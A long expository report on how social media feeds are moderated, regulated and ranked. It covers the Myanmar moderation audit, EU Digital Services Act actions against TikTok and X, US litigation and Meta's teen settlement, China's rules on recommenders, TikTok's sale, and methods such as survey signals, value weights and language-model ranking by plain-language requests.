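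Human Rights Myanmar tested how Facebook's moderation now works in Myanmar, where it had failed badly. Between August 2025 and July 2026, its researchers found 232 public posts that, in their judgment, international law would allow or require states to restrict. More than half were about the Rohingya. After a month, Facebook or the people who posted them had removed 132. The researchers reported the other 100, and Facebook removed three. It removed 13 more on appeal, which left 84 online. Most rejections of reports came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and most rejections of appeals came exactly 156 hours after the appeal. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that the system automatically closed cases when a deadline passed, but can't prove it.

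Facebook does more in Myanmar than it did in 2017. The 3% success rate for reports is low partly because the researchers reported only posts that had already stayed up for a month, which probably included the hardest cases. There was no similar audit before January 2025, so this one can't show whether Meta's changes made things worse.

### Free expression on both sides

The strongest objection to moderation is that a private company decides what people may say about politics, without a court and often without giving a useful reason. Companies also make many mistakes. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in one quarter, which could still mean nearly 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items. Some wrongly removed posts are important, such as videos shared to expose killings, which a classifier may mislabel as celebrating violence.

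Leaving posts up can also silence people. BSR found that threats and hate speech on Facebook had led activists, women and minorities in Myanmar to censor themselves, which a count of deleted posts does not measure. BSR also credited Facebook with greatly expanding free expression in the country, where activists relied on the platform to organise peaceful protests. Most of the local people BSR consulted worried more about their safety than about excessive removals.

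Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* reproduces the United Nations mission's recommendation that platforms base moderation on human rights law and respect users' freedom of expression. Under that law, a restriction must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate. This supports removing a call to kill someone and favours labelling or demoting a misleading claim that poses little immediate danger. It also supports different thresholds in different places. Wrongly removing a post may do similar harm in Ohio and Myanmar, but leaving up a call to drive out a minority is far more dangerous where an army is already doing so.

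## What governments want from feeds

Few governments run a feed themselves. They influence feeds by changing what companies must do, what they can be sued for or who owns them, or by pressuring their staff.

| Means | How it works | Who mainly gains | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Injured people can sue the company | Those people and their families | Authors whose lawful posts a nervous company removes |
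| Design duties | The company must assess risks or change features | Users, above all children | The company, and users who liked the feature |
| Takedown orders | A court or official orders the removal of particular posts | Victims of those posts, or officials who dislike criticism | Authors and readers |
| Ownership rules | A state decides who may own the platform | Security agencies and approved buyers | The old owner, and users if the new one has political aims |
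| Informal pressure | Officials ask, complain or threaten | Whoever holds office | Users, who may never hear of it |

Takedown orders are the oldest of these methods and have the least to do with ranking, because they target individual posts and accounts and don't change the recommender. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent after a victim reports them. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024 after the company refused to suspend accounts the court had named, and lifted the block in October once X complied.

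### What the EU requires of large platforms

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess each year the "systemic risks" that arise from their services, including their recommenders. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, and lists changing the recommender as one option.

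Articles 34 and 35 serve several parties but provide no rule for weighing their interests against each other. Demoting a misleading claim about vaccines may protect public health but limit free expression somewhat, and the company has to make the first decision about how to balance the two. It also writes the first assessment of its own product, which it knows better than anyone but has a strong incentive to judge favorably. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, reports complaints from civil society groups that the companies' data do not always support the claims in these assessments.

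Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed would qualify, but so would a list of the country's most popular videos, which can reward engagement as strongly as a personalised feed does. Users also have to choose this version themselves. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta because its apps kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had picked the alternative.

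Article 38 will probably give people more control over their feeds but do little to improve politics. In the experiments on X and Facebook, removing the ranked feed did not change political attitudes, and Facebook's chronological feed showed more posts from untrustworthy sources.

### The cases against TikTok

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. Negreiro and Anaç call this the first enforcement action aimed at a platform's architecture instead of illegal content, data protection or competition. The term "addictive design" doesn't appear in the Act, so the Commission relied on platforms' duty to assess risks to health and wellbeing.

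The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as addictive features. The Commission says these features put users on "autopilot" by constantly supplying new videos. This resembles the impulsive self in the two-selves model. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

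TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

TikTok could breach Article 34 by failing to study children's use at night, even if a proper study would have found no harm. Because the Commission doesn't have to prove that the app made anyone ill, its case is easier to win than a lawsuit over an injury, but a win would show less about how feeds affect people. Allcott and colleagues' findings on self-control support the Commission's general concern, though they don't cover TikTok.

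Two more preliminary findings followed. In July the Commission accused TikTok of not doing enough to protect minors from risks such as cyberbullying and predatory behaviour, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). The second finding, on 6 November, concerned the "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) points out that the reasoning has implications for every large platform with a similar feed.

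The loop the Commission describes is how personalisation normally works, and it is harmless for subjects like gardening. TikTok could weaken it for selected subjects, but would then have to decide which videos about sadness harm a lonely teenager and which comfort them. The experiment in which hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health suggests that guessing is risky, so any change should be tested in a randomised trial that measures wellbeing as well as viewing time.

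Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, sees the findings as confirming Amnesty International's research on depressive and suicidal content in children's feeds, and calls for binding design rules instead of piecemeal fixes. With such rules, the Commission would not have to argue each case for years, as it has with TikTok since opening its investigation in February 2024. But the rules would also write into law today's guesses about which features do harm. Negreiro and Anaç expect that a planned Digital Fairness Act may require companies to switch off manipulative features.

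All three findings are preliminary. TikTok has the right to inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it can rule. A fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Negreiro and Anaç put the maximum at €1.8 billion or more, based on TikTok's estimated turnover of at least €30 billion in 2025. Stokel-Walker puts it at about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion in turnover that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for.

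### The fine on X

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that suggested it had verified an account's owner when it had not meaningfully done so. Its public archive of advertisements was too slow and incomplete to be useful. X also obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. The company challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

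The fine did not concern any post that X had left up or promoted. The breach over researchers' access matters most for understanding feeds, because scientists without access have to work around the company, as Piccardi and colleagues did with a browser extension. In January 2026 the Commission widened a separate investigation to cover X's recommender, including the move to a system based on Grok.

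### Two shields for American companies

American companies have more legal protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. A newspaper can be sued for printing a libellous letter, but Facebook generally can't be sued over a user's libellous post. The section also protects companies that remove material in good faith. Companies gain most from this, but users benefit too, because a platform that was liable for every post would allow far fewer of them. People harmed by a post can still sue its author, but the author may be anonymous or unable to pay damages.

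The First Amendment also protects platforms. In 2021 Florida and Texas restricted how large platforms could moderate posts, and Texas forbade them to remove or demote posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Both states said they were protecting their citizens from censorship by companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent the cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis. But the majority wrote that a platform is expressing itself when it chooses and orders posts by its own content standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views.

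The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Real feeds are hard to classify this way. X's model, for example, predicts from behaviour who will reply, but X's staff decide how much a reply counts and which posts the filters remove.

The two legal protections can also conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that if a feed is the company's own expression, its recommendations are the company's own speech, and Section 230 covers only other people's speech. A different appeals court took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise the killer. The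 court held that Section 230 barred her claim because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them.

The Philadelphia court's argument is neat but not conclusive, because a legislature could accept that an anthology's editor expresses something by choosing the pieces and still decide that only the contributors should be liable for what they wrote. If the court's view prevailed, companies would have reason to stop recommending anything that might lead to a lawsuit, including frank videos about suicide prevention. Under the opposing view, families could rarely recover damages for harm that a recommendation caused.

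### Pressure without orders

Officials can also contact platforms directly. Two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's contacts with platforms about posts on Covid-19 and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the case by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue. They had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused particular restrictions on their posts or were likely to cause more, so the Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, it had confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing speech.

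Demotion makes the rule hard to enforce, because authors who don't notice that their posts have sunk won't suspect that an official requested it.

Donald Trump signed an order against federal censorship on his first day back in office in January 2025. That October, his attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Facebook had removed a page tracking immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company. She said people were using the page to target agents, though its users may only have wanted to know where the agents were. The Biden administration had also cited safety when it pressed platforms to remove posts, and in neither case did a judge examine the posts first.

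### Feeds for minors

American states have shifted from regulating what feeds contain to regulating how they work, mostly for children. California passed a law in 2024 that forbids platforms to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term roughly means a feed that ranks posts using data about the user. From January 2027, companies must also make reasonable efforts to determine which users are minors. New York passed a similar law in 2024 and left its attorney general to write the detailed rules.

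NetChoice, the industry group behind the *Moody* case, challenged the California law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand, because whether a personalised feed counts as expression depends on how it works. The court blocked a provision that required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. These laws put parents' wishes ahead of the company's and often ahead of the child's. They also burden adults, because a platform can't identify minors without checking everyone's age.

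### The trials over addictive design

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over harm to young people. Because Section 230 limits companies' liability for what users post, most of the lawsuits blame design features such as endless scrolling and notifications rather than individual posts. Ranking is also a design feature, but it works by choosing posts, so a jury can't easily separate the harm done by the ranking from the harm done by the posts.

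In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded a young woman $6 million. Negreiro and Anaç describe it as the first time an American jury had held major social media companies liable for addictive design. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The verdict is compatible with the small average effects researchers have measured, because the jurors had to decide only whether the companies' negligence had probably harmed one person.

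Companies have kept most other cases from reaching a verdict.

- In May Meta settled what would have been the first trial of a school district's claim, according to Levine, Carville and Mekelburg (2026), in *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*.
- In July a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial. YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had already settled with him, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, reports.
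- On 2 November Snap settled with two teenagers who blamed it for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026) has the details). This ended the second Los Angeles test trial during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Alphabet, Meta and TikTok had settled earlier.

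Settlements pay plaintiffs sooner and help companies keep their documents from becoming public, but they don't resolve the legal question. The Los Angeles verdict is still one of the few tests of the argument, and a higher court could reverse it.

New Mexico took its case against Meta to judgment. In March a jury found that the company had committed thousands of violations, with penalties of $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people, and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta disagrees with the verdict, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

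### What Meta agreed to change

Meta's $18 billion settlement with the states came in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. A judge approved the main part, a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states, the day it was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The deal binds Meta by court order, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains, so the company can't quietly drop the changes as it could an internal policy. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Ortutay and Grantham-Philips's *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (2026) describe the main terms for users under 18.

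| Measure | On by default? | If rival platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | Yes; only a parent can lift it | One hour a day |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes; only a parent can lift it | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| No notifications at night or in school hours | Yes | |
| Hidden like counts | Yes | |
| Feed without personalisation | No | |
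| Video autoplay off | No | |

The settlement restricts time much more firmly than ranking. Teenagers can ask for an unpersonalised feed, but otherwise the recommender will still choose what they see during their two hours. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, compared this to rationing cigarettes and objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a child safety group, wanted the recommendation algorithms turned off by default. Very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" reminder until Meta turned it on by default, and even then they could swipe it away.

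A time limit still has advantages. A court can check whether an app closed after two hours far more easily than whether a feed was good for someone. The limit also caps the damage from moreish content without anyone having to define such content.

About 30% of the settlement money, or $5.3 billion, depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting the same measures and making a similar payout, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. This condition gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors as well. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will work properly only if its rivals join in. That would suit Meta commercially, since teenagers locked out of Instagram could otherwise move to TikTok, but the argument also has merit. In Bursztyn and colleagues' study, many students wanted to leave a platform only if their friends left too,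 and a limit shared across platforms comes closer to that than a limit set by one company.

The settlement doesn't end the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes.

### China's rules on recommendation

China regulated recommenders before the EU's duties took effect. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, give users rights similar to those in EU law. Companies must tell people that they use an algorithm and explain its basic principles. They must offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a simple way to switch recommendations off, and they must let users delete the labels the system has attached to them. They may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction, or use them to charge some customers unfairly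 high prices. Delivery platforms must protect pay and rest time for the workers their software directs.

The same provisions require recommenders to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", which in practice means promoting material acceptable to the Communist Party. Companies must place such material prominently, including on home pages, in top search results and in lists of trending topics. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the authorities.

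In November 2024 Chinese regulators began a campaign against, among other things, "information cocoons", their term for filter bubbles. A feed that stops narrowing people's interests would serve many users, and it would also make it easier to show the state's message to someone who had only watched cooking videos. A Chinese user may be better protected than an American one against price discrimination and still have no way to ask for a feed that includes criticism of the government. Turning off personalisation won't help, because the state's priorities also apply to the non-personalised feed.

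### Who controls TikTok's American feed

The United States responded to a feed it distrusted by trying to change its owner. A law passed in April 2024 required ByteDance, which is based in China, to sell TikTok's American business or lose its place in app stores. Congress feared that China could collect Americans' data and secretly influence what they watched. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk to data. It did not have to decide whether the fear of foreign influence would have been enough on its own, and a ruling on that ground would have been harder to reconcile with *Moody*.

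Many Americans did not share the government's aim. The Pew Research Center found that support for a TikTok ban fell from 50% of adults in March 2023 to 34% in early 2025. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in his first term, repeatedly postponed enforcement in his second while his officials negotiated a sale.

The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15% of a new joint venture, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture is responsible for American users' data and content moderation. It is also to retrain the recommendation algorithm on that data, with Oracle overseeing its security. ByteDance's side of the business kept advertising and e-commerce.

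Control of the algorithm is thus divided. ByteDance designed the system, but the American venture can retrain and adjust its copy. China has restricted exports of recommendation technology since 2020, so Beijing had to approve the deal, and in September 2025 a Chinese official described the arrangement as a licence. The 2024 law bars ByteDance and the American venture from cooperating to run the algorithm after a sale. Critics doubt that a licence from ByteDance complies with this ban, though Trump formally declared that the deal does.

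Whoever owns a feed can set its weights, so retraining it on American data doesn't remove political influence. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump. Within days of the sale, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the administration, and the company blamed a power failure at a data centre. An audit by Ibrahim and colleagues found a tilt towards Republicans in 2024, when ByteDance was in charge, so finding one today wouldn't prove that the new owners had caused it. Researchers would have to repeat the audit and look for a change.

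### The quarrel over censorship

American officials treated the EU's fine on X as an attack on free speech. Vice-President JD Vance accused the European Commission of punishing X for refusing to censor, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States for allegedly pressing American platforms to suppress American opinions. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

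The accusation is wrong about the fine, since checkmarks, an advertising archive and data for researchers don't determine what anyone may say. It is stronger against the wider law, because "civic discourse" is a vague term and a company facing a fine of 6% of turnover may demote lawful posts to be safe. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Trump on X, Breton wrote to Musk about the interview and warned him about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said it had not approved the letter, but it still came from an official with power over Musk's company, and it was the sort of informal pressure the plaintiffs in *Murthy* complained of.

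European officials reply that the Act leaves it to other EU and national laws to define illegal speech, and that American companies must obey local law when they do business in Europe. German law, for example, forbids Holocaust denial, which the First Amendment protects. Each government is defending a rule that many of its citizens support, and no single worldwide feed could satisfy both.

The American position also serves American companies. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's looser moderation in January 2025, he said he would work with Trump against foreign governments that pursue American companies. The dispute could poorly represent people on both sides, because hiding platform data doesn't help an American who wants fewer limits on speech, and letters like Breton's don't help a European who wants independent research on X.

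Companies could avoid some of the conflict by applying different rules in different places. Meta evidently can, since its new limits for teenagers apply only in the United States. But a single set of rules is cheaper, and posts cross borders. If a company demotes a post everywhere to satisfy the European Union, Americans see less of it. Relaxing a rule everywhere to please the US government also affects users in Myanmar.

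## Ranking by what users say they want

EU law and Meta's settlement over teenagers' mental health both let users opt out of the personalised feed, and many Americans say they would like to. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones.

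Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian article on the August 2026 survey, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. Age could also explain much of why heavy users like it more. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 1,156 adult American citizens, 51% of people under 30 preferred an algorithm, compared with 16% of older adults. The younger group was also more likely to spend at least five hours a day on social media (43%, compared with 13%). Overall, 51% of respondents preferred chronological feeds. The five-point drop since then could be chance, because the earlier survey alone had a margin of error of about four points.

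People may also judge feeds in general differently from the posts in them. In Milli and colleagues' audit, Twitter users slightly preferred the tweets that engagement ranking had picked. A chronological feed also lets users express what they want only by following or unfollowing accounts, while four other methods let them express more.

| Method | What users provide | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
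| Survey signals | Answers about a few posts, from a sample of users | Predicts everyone's answers and adds the prediction to each post's score |
| Value weights | Settings for values such as caring or tradition | Rates posts for those values and re-ranks the feed |
| Requests in plain language | A sentence such as "never recommend me war movies" | Predicts how well each item fits and adds that to its score |
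| Choice of feed | A subscription to a feed that somebody else made | Shows the posts chosen by the feed's maker |

### Predicting survey answers

A survey signal starts with a question about a single post, such as whether it was worth the user's time. The company puts the question to a random sample of users, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds the prediction to the ranking:

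score = engagement score + survey weight × predicted chance of a good answer.

A company that ranks posts partly by users' survey answers still decides how much those answers count. Suppose a quarrel has an engagement score of 0.7 and a guide to fixing bicycles has 0.5. The model predicts a 20% chance that a user would rate the quarrel well in a survey, and a 60% chance for the guide. The company multiplies each chance by a survey weight and adds the result to the engagement score. With a weight of 0.25, the quarrel ranks higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. With a weight of 1, the guide ranks higher, by 1.1 to 0.9.

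*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Predictions that weak will often be wrong about a particular person and post, but they can still improve feeds on average.

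The most detailed public example is Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well the video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who responds, reduces them to yes or no, and trains a small model on them. When Meta's older rules predicted that a video matched someone's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The new model also found 66.1% of the real matches, up from 45.4%.

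Meta then ran an A/B test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, without saying by how much. This fills part of a gap that Cunningham and colleagues had described two years earlier. They knew of no clear public evidence that survey models correlate with long-term retention. Several platforms at their workshop had models that did, but not every survey worked.

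The choice of question matters. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) asked people whether they intended to come back for similar content, and their answers predicted next-day return better than engagement or other surveys did. That makes the question useful to a company, but someone with a compulsive habit could truthfully answer yes. Meta's question about interests has a similar weakness, since a video can match someone's interests and still keep them up too late. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

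Companies can also choose a survey question because they expect it to produce the answers they want. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world", and former employees say the company picked that question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may well have served the public, but if they are right, Facebook was using its users' answers to justify a decision it already favoured.

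Meta's model also takes the main system's engagement predictions as inputs, along with other data on users and videos. It can learn that a certain mix of clicks and viewing time tends to go with disappointment. But it will give similar ratings to two videos that look alike in the data, even if one leaves people feeling worse.

Surveys also have practical drawbacks. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports that showing surveys on LinkedIn consistently lowered business metrics in the short term, since a survey takes up space that could have held an article or an ad. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommenders, says that people tire of surveys and that some kinds of people answer more often than others. It proposes paying a panel of users to answer regularly, which would also show how their opinions change as the feed changes.

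### Ranking by values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues let users decide which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic human values their feeds promote. Schwartz arranges these values in a circle, with similar ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite, so caring is across from achievement and power.

The language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and rates how strongly it supports each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. Then

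score = sum of (user's weight × post's rating for that value).

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, nature to 0.5 and power to −1. A post about volunteers cleaning a river, rated 4 for caring and 6 for nature, scores 4 + 3 = 7. A post praising a ruthless business takeover, rated 5 for power, scores −5. A friend's joke that expresses none of these values scores 0, so it ranks below the river post no matter how funny it is.

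GPT-4o rates posts about as well as people do. On 4,562 posts from X, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

To find out whether users would notice the change, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 Americans two versions of their own X feed side by side. One kept X's order and the other ranked posts by a value the participant held strongly. When asked which feed contained more of that value, participants chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were right 90% of the time for caring but only 47% for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting people.

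In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with about 62% for those who changed more than one. Changing a third or fourth slider made little further difference. The experiments mainly measured recognition and effort, so they do not show whether people would enjoy these feeds or keep using them.

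When participants built feeds with all 19 sliders, the order of posts had almost nothing in common with X's. The average rank correlation was 0.06, so a pair of posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see, but the correlation is weak evidence for this, because sorting posts by length would probably also give a figure near zero. A more informative result is that X's feeds most strongly expressed pleasure and novelty, while participants' settings gave the largest boost to posts about the welfare of other people and of nature.

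The rating scale gives a 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts that have nothing to do with it, which would be a problem on a real platform. Someone who sets tolerance to 1 will see more posts in favour of tolerance, but the software will give an attack on a minority the same score as a football result. The method also works only on posts that X has already selected, about 210 to 270 per comparison, so if few of them are about nature, the nature slider has little to promote.

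### Turning a sentence into a ranking signal

No slider expresses a wish for "respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a way to add such requests to an ordinary recommender:

score = usual score + control weight × predicted fit with the request.

Asking a language model how well every item fits what a user says they want would take billions of answers per request on a large platform, so Carroll and colleagues do most of the computation in advance.

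1. A language model invents requests that users might make, and another judges how well particular items satisfy them. For the film version, this produced 220,000 examples.
2. The researchers use these judgements to train a two-tower model, the design X uses to find posts from strangers. One half makes embeddings (lists of numbers) of requests, and the other makes embeddings of items.
3. The software calculates and stores the embeddings of all the items.
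4. When someone types a request, the software calculates one new embedding and compares it with the stored ones to predict the fit.

This is fast enough to search the whole catalogue, so a request can bring in items that the usual recommender would not have considered, whereas value weights only reorder the items already selected.

Carroll and colleagues tested CTRL-Rec with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films using genre and decade filters, and another eight using the same filters plus written requests. The first four measures in the table are ratings from 1 to 7.

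| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% (not significant) |

The gain in ease of expression is large, and the drop in films people had already seen does not depend on their opinion of the software. The higher ratings for control and satisfaction are less certain because participants knew when they were using the new feature, and Stray and colleagues note that even controls that do nothing can please users. The study had only 19 participants, too few to rule out a moderate loss of engagement.

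Films are an easier test than posts because language models are trained on a great deal of text about well-known films, while for a post written a minute ago they have only its content to work from. The participants were also film enthusiasts, who may enjoy describing what they want to watch. CTRL-Rec scores items one at a time, so it cannot handle a request about the whole feed, such as one for half news and half comedy.

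### Feeds made by other people

Users can also leave the ranking to someone they trust. On Bluesky, anyone can write a program that reads public posts and selects some of them. When a subscriber opens that feed, Bluesky gets an ordered list of posts from the program, then fetches and displays them. The program can use any rule its maker likes, such as newest first, only posts by astronomers or nothing about politics. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention two tools, Skyfeed and Graze, that help people build such feeds. Bluesky users can also subscribe to different moderation services.

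The "middleware" proposal would bring this kind of choice to the largest platforms. In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed that independent companies provide software that sits between a platform and its users and ranks or filters what the users see. They wanted to reduce the political power of a few companies without giving it to the government. Partnership on AI's workshop suggested a similar marketplace of feeds, in which a user might choose a ranking designed by the BBC, or a doctor's feed for health information.

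Middleware's main attraction is that people could change their feed without leaving the platform their friends use. In Bursztyn and colleagues' study, many students stayed on TikTok and Instagram because everyone else was there. Changing the ranking might make their time on the platform more worthwhile, though they would still have the same reason to stay.

Letting an outside company rank people's feeds is harder on Facebook than on Bluesky, because many Facebook posts are private. The company has to read posts by a user's friends, who may never have agreed to this. It also has to pay for software and staff. If it earns money from advertising, it will have the same reason as Facebook to keep people scrolling.

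Demand may also be low. In YouGov's January 2025 survey, only 4% of Americans said they would most like an editorial team or an appointed user to select the posts they see. The idea might be more popular if users could choose the editor, but the survey did not ask about that.

### Few people change the settings

Three of these methods work only for users who take some action. Companies at the Partnership on AI workshop said that only 1% or 2% of their users adjusted a control. Cunningham and colleagues put the share at a few per cent at most, not counting the choice of whom to follow. They also cite research showing that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of its algorithmic feed, far below the 46% of Americans who say they prefer chronological feeds.

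Inertia explains part of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn it on themselves, 0.72% did. When Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on and the rest turned it off. Neither figure measures how many people want to hide likes, because the first leaves out people who would like the setting but never look for it, and the second includes people who don't care.

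Better design could lead more people to use controls. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold, though most people would probably still not use them. Requests in plain language may be easier to understand than a page of settings, but workshop participants doubted that people who won't press a button would write out a request.

A control can still benefit people who never use it if the company learns from those who do. Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of posts to predict which posts other people would dislike. Adding that prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Organised groups could use the button against opponents, so some platforms limit how much any one user's clicks count.

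Survey signals also have the advantage that a company can change everyone's feed after asking only a few users. A company could set default value weights for everyone, but the feed would then reflect the company's idea of good values instead of the user's.

### Aspirations and echo chambers

People may also ask for a feed they admire and then not read it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that 94% of the participants who could use every slider chose weights that correlated positively with their own values. But every participant had just filled in a 57-question survey about those values, which probably encouraged them to think about their principles. People might set the sliders differently during ordinary use of X.

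An aspiration can still be a real preference. In the two-selves model, only the reflective self's wishes count, and a feed that follows them may help people do what they already want. The problem arises when users ask for something they don't want even on reflection, for example because they wish to appear well read. Surveys about a post someone has just seen are less prone to this problem than general questions about values. To test the other methods, researchers could let people use a feed for several months, remind them regularly that they can change it, and see how many keep it.

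A feed that follows a user's wishes can also show them only one side. Milli and colleagues found this when they ranked tweets by stated preference, because people asked to see less from their political opponents. Value weights could have the same effect even if none of them is about politics. For example, a user who sets the weights for tradition and obedience to rules to −1 will lose many conservative posts.

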